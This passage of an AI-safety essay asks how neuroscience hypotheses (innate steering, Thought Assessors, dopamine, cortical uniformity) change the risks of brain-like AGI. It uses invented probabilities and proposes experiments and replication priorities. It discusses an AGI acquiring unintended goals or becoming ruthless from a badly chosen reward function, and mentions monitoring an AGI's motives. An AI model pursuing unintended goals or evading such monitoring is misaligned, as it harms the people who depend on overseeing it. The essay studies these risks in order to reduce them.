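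Inborn content would also make human kindness harder to copy. Suppose babies have a circuit in the cortex that recognises distress and another in the hypothalamus that reacts to it. Developers who copied only the hypothalamic circuit would give their AGI a drive that never switched on.

The delay helps if it slows the building of brain-like AGI more than it slows the work on social instincts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building brain-like AGI would take 15 years and working out the social instincts would take 20. The remedy would then come five years too late.

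- If inborn content adds 10 years to building the AGI and 3 to working out the instincts, the remedy arrives two years early.
- If it adds 10 years to building the AGI and 20 to working out the instincts, the remedy arrives 15 years late.

Inborn knowledge of how objects move would mostly delay the AGI. Inborn knowledge of people would probably delay the remedy more than the AGI, because developers can build a very capable AGI without human social knowledge. For the same reason, the argument about indifference would hardly change. Copying a ready-made sympathy circuit might make an AGI somewhat kind, but developers who were racing would have little reason to copy it.

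The remaining question is whether code could refer to an AGI's concepts. Turner sets out three possibilities:

1. Genes overcome this problem in a way that developers could copy.
2. Genes overcome it in a way that developers can't copy.
3. Genes can't refer directly to most of the concepts that matter.

He favours the third possibility and thinks that either the first or the third would be very important for AI alignment. If the cortex had an innate concept of a person in a predictable place, the third would look much less likely, and developers would very much want to know whether they could build the same thing into an AI.

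Turner adds that genes might be unable to access learned concepts even if the cortex didn't learn from scratch. He cites people born blind, whose brains develop very different functional areas. A genetic circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others. He grants that evolution might have found some other way to detect the concept. His argument also assumes that the concept is in a very different place in blind people, and Makin and Krakauer's doubts about how much the cortex reorganises suggest that it might not be.

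None of this helps with a goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease, for which nobody expects an inborn concept.

### If human motives have other sources

The evidence on hunger is too strong for the innate steering hypothesis to fail completely. A partial failure, in which it explains hunger but not morality, is much more plausible.

What a failure means for safety depends on what takes the hypothesis's place. The 0.5 in the worked example is an average. Suppose that the 0.3 chance of innate steering being false splits in two. There is a 0.1 chance that kindness comes from innate circuits somewhere else in the brain, and a 0.2 chance that people get it from their culture. If unintended goals have a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, the average is

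(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2) ÷ 0.3 = 0.5

Experimental evidence that kindness comes from another innate circuit would refute Byrnes's anatomical claim without weakening his warning. Strong evidence that kindness comes from culture would cut the estimated chance of unintended goals by more than half.

Beren Millidge defends something like the cultural possibility in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He argues that human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns through language, and that links to simpler reward signals help connect these concepts to behaviour. He expects many of the details to be wrong but thinks the core is true. If he's right, developers who want a kind AGI should pay more attention to what it reads and hears. They would still need to choose its rewards carefully, because a bad choice could connect its behaviour to something other than its concept of kindness.

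If the innate steering hypothesis failed, that would also undermine some uses of neuroscience in AI safety but not others. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews a range of proposals. One is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, which would be much less useful if human kindness didn't come from them. Two others are to train AI systems on recordings of brain activity and to simulate a brain together with its body. Both try to reproduce what the brain does, so they could work wherever its goals come from. But the paper warns that a naive copy would have our weaknesses as well as our strengths.

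A developer could also stop trying to copy human drives. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes says he wouldn't be surprised if some drive that no animal has ever had turned out to be very good for safety. Nobody has found one, but the search doesn't depend on any hypothesis about where human compassion comes from.

### If the brain has no Thought Assessors

If human brains don't use Thought Assessors, Byrnes's proposal for monitoring an AGI's motives would be almost unaffected, because it uses the brain only as an illustration. But we would lose one reason to think that such predictors can stay accurate enough to guide a fairly intelligent mind.

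The plan to copy social instincts would be weakened more. Byrnes uses Thought Assessors to reconcile innate motives with a cortex that has to learn its concepts. Without them or a substitute, it is hard to believe in both learning from scratch and innate steering. Evidence against Thought Assessors should therefore lower confidence in at least one of the other two hypotheses. Someone who is very sure that the cortex learns from scratch should start to doubt innate steering, and vice versa.

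A commenter on Turner's essay suggests another way that ideas in the cortex could become tied to older brain circuits for bodily reactions. Those circuits evolved long before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so the ties would form without any special machinery. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off some of the body's fear response. Turner expected some of this to happen but knew of no evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. If the commenter is right, developers who wanted to copy human motives might have to give an AGI something like a body's internal signals.

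A milder failure would be that the brain has an assessor for valence but no others. That assessor alone could still explain how a child comes to want the toffees in a red tin. But Byrnes's explanation of sympathy would fail, because it needs a separate prediction of displeasure that the brain can attribute to someone else.

### If dopamine isn't the teaching signal

The safety conclusions would change little if neuroscientists replaced TD learning with ANCCR, or decided that dopamine serves several functions at once, as long as some innate signal still trained what an animal wants.

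The conclusions would change a lot if the brain had no such reward signal at all. A brain-like AGI then wouldn't learn its goals from reward, so the worry that a badly written reward function would make it ruthless would no longer apply. Byrnes could also no longer draw hope from people, who on his account learn from reward without becoming ruthless. The stimulation experiments make this very unlikely.

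### What happens to the more hopeful arguments

Hawkins's argument depends on innate steering at least as much as Byrnes's does. If greed and the will to survive could arise in the cortex, a copy of the cortex would no longer be a harmless map. In the worked example, refuting innate steering lowers confidence in unintended goals to 0.5. Byrnes's warning would still stand, but Hawkins would lose his main reason for not worrying.

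Inborn content in the cortex would weaken Hawkins's safety claim less, unless that content included motives. If the cortex is not uniform, his machine would be harder to build but no more dangerous.

Shard theory depends on a different premise, that innate rewards have to be simple. If genes can refer to a concept like another person's distress, evolution may have built concern for others more or less directly, and human kindness would no longer be evidence of how much simple rewards can achieve. The theory also fails if innate rewards don't shape human values, because then nothing would form the shards. Even so, its hopeful conclusion could still hold, because Millidge's account offers another way for good values to develop without anyone specifying them exactly.

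*The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, questions whether genes influence human values as little as the theory suggests. Heritability is weak evidence on this point. Mathematical ability is also partly heritable, though nobody thinks genes encode algebra. Genes could affect both mathematical ability and values by changing how quickly certain areas of the cortex learn. In the discussion of the critique, Byrnes adds that the innate reward function changes with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty. A genetic influence that appears late in life therefore needn't come from a value built into the cortex.

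Some evidence against Byrnes's view would support shard theory. If there were no special circuits for sympathy, but innate rewards still shaped human values, simpler rewards would have to account for human kindness. That would make it more plausible that developers could also produce kindness in AGI with simple rewards.

### Which test would move the conclusions most?

The rule also shows which experiments are worth doing for the sake of safety. Call the probability of a hypothesis *p*, and let the *gap* be the difference between a conclusion's probability when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If an experiment settles the hypothesis completely, the conclusion rises or falls by an average of

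2 × p × (1 − p) × gap

The formula gives a high value when the hypothesis is uncertain and the conclusion depends heavily on it. For innate steering, it gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.126 for unintended goals and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.105 for copying social instincts. Suppose the dopamine hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 but makes a difference of only 0.025 to unintended goals. A perfect test of it would then move that conclusion by 0.012 on average, about a tenth as far as a perfect test of innate steering would.

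The most valuable experiment would test kindness rather than hunger, since hardly anyone doubts the answer on hunger. One candidate is the rat experiment that separates Byrnes's explanation of sympathy from Millidge's. If silencing the neurons that signal another rat's presence stopped the rats from helping but not from learning to avoid pain, concern for others would seem to depend on a special innate circuit. That would make a kind AGI less likely to appear by accident, but it would also give developers a circuit to copy. If the rats kept helping, both conclusions would weaken and shard theory would look more plausible.

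The experiment wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because helping a trapped rat is very different from wanting justice for a stranger. If each possible result were three times as likely under one explanation as under the other, the experiment would change the probability of unintended goals by 0.063 on average, using the numbers for innate steering. That is half as much as a perfect test would change it.

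Work on social drives is also less likely than work on uniformity to make AI much more powerful without making it much safer. Byrnes wishes everyone would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress, because those details would add far more to AI's power than to its safety. Mineault and colleagues likewise prefer research that improves safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. Finding out whether the whole cortex shares one learning rule could easily fail that test. There is also plenty left to discover about the signals that train the brain, which Marblestone calls "deeply underexplored" in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

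### Checking the experiments themselves

These calculations assume that published results are real, but large replication projects have shown that many findings in several sciences don't hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) proposed an organised effort to check research on the psychology and neuroscience of human values before AI developers design systems around it.

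Nobody can repeat every study, so the proposal is to start with "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate studies on something like a wiki and then debate which to repeat. They could do this informally or use the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions in rounds and revise them after seeing what the others think. The suggested model is the Center for Open Science, which has organised replications in psychology and cancer biology with modest resources.

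Their first candidate is research on how much of human emotion is innate. Some scientists trace emotions to programs that evolution has conserved, while Barrett questions both the reliability of the older studies and their interpretation. Sarma and his co-authors recognise that repeating experiments can't end every such dispute. For "linchpin controversies", they suggest workshops, special journal issues and quicker exchanges between experts.

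In one proposed approach, an AI learns what people value by watching what they do. If neuroscience gives it a more accurate starting guess, it needs fewer examples and should make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. If the innate steering hypothesis fails, this plan would be much less affected than a plan to copy social instincts. The AI would start with a worse guess but could keep correcting it, provided its designers hadn't made it too confident in that guess.

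Some safety claims about brain-like AGI depend heavily on particular findings about the brain. If another laboratory could not reproduce the circuit for loneliness in mice, there would be less reason to think that social motives have specific innate sources. If rats craving salt did not rush to the cue they had learned to dread, Byrnes would lose his most striking evidence for Thought Assessors. The rewired ferrets are also important, but Makin and Krakauer accept the results and dispute only what they mean. Repeating Burke and colleagues' experiment on the time between rewards would matter a good deal to theories of dopamine, but neither outcome would change the reasons an AGI's developers have to worry about its reward function.
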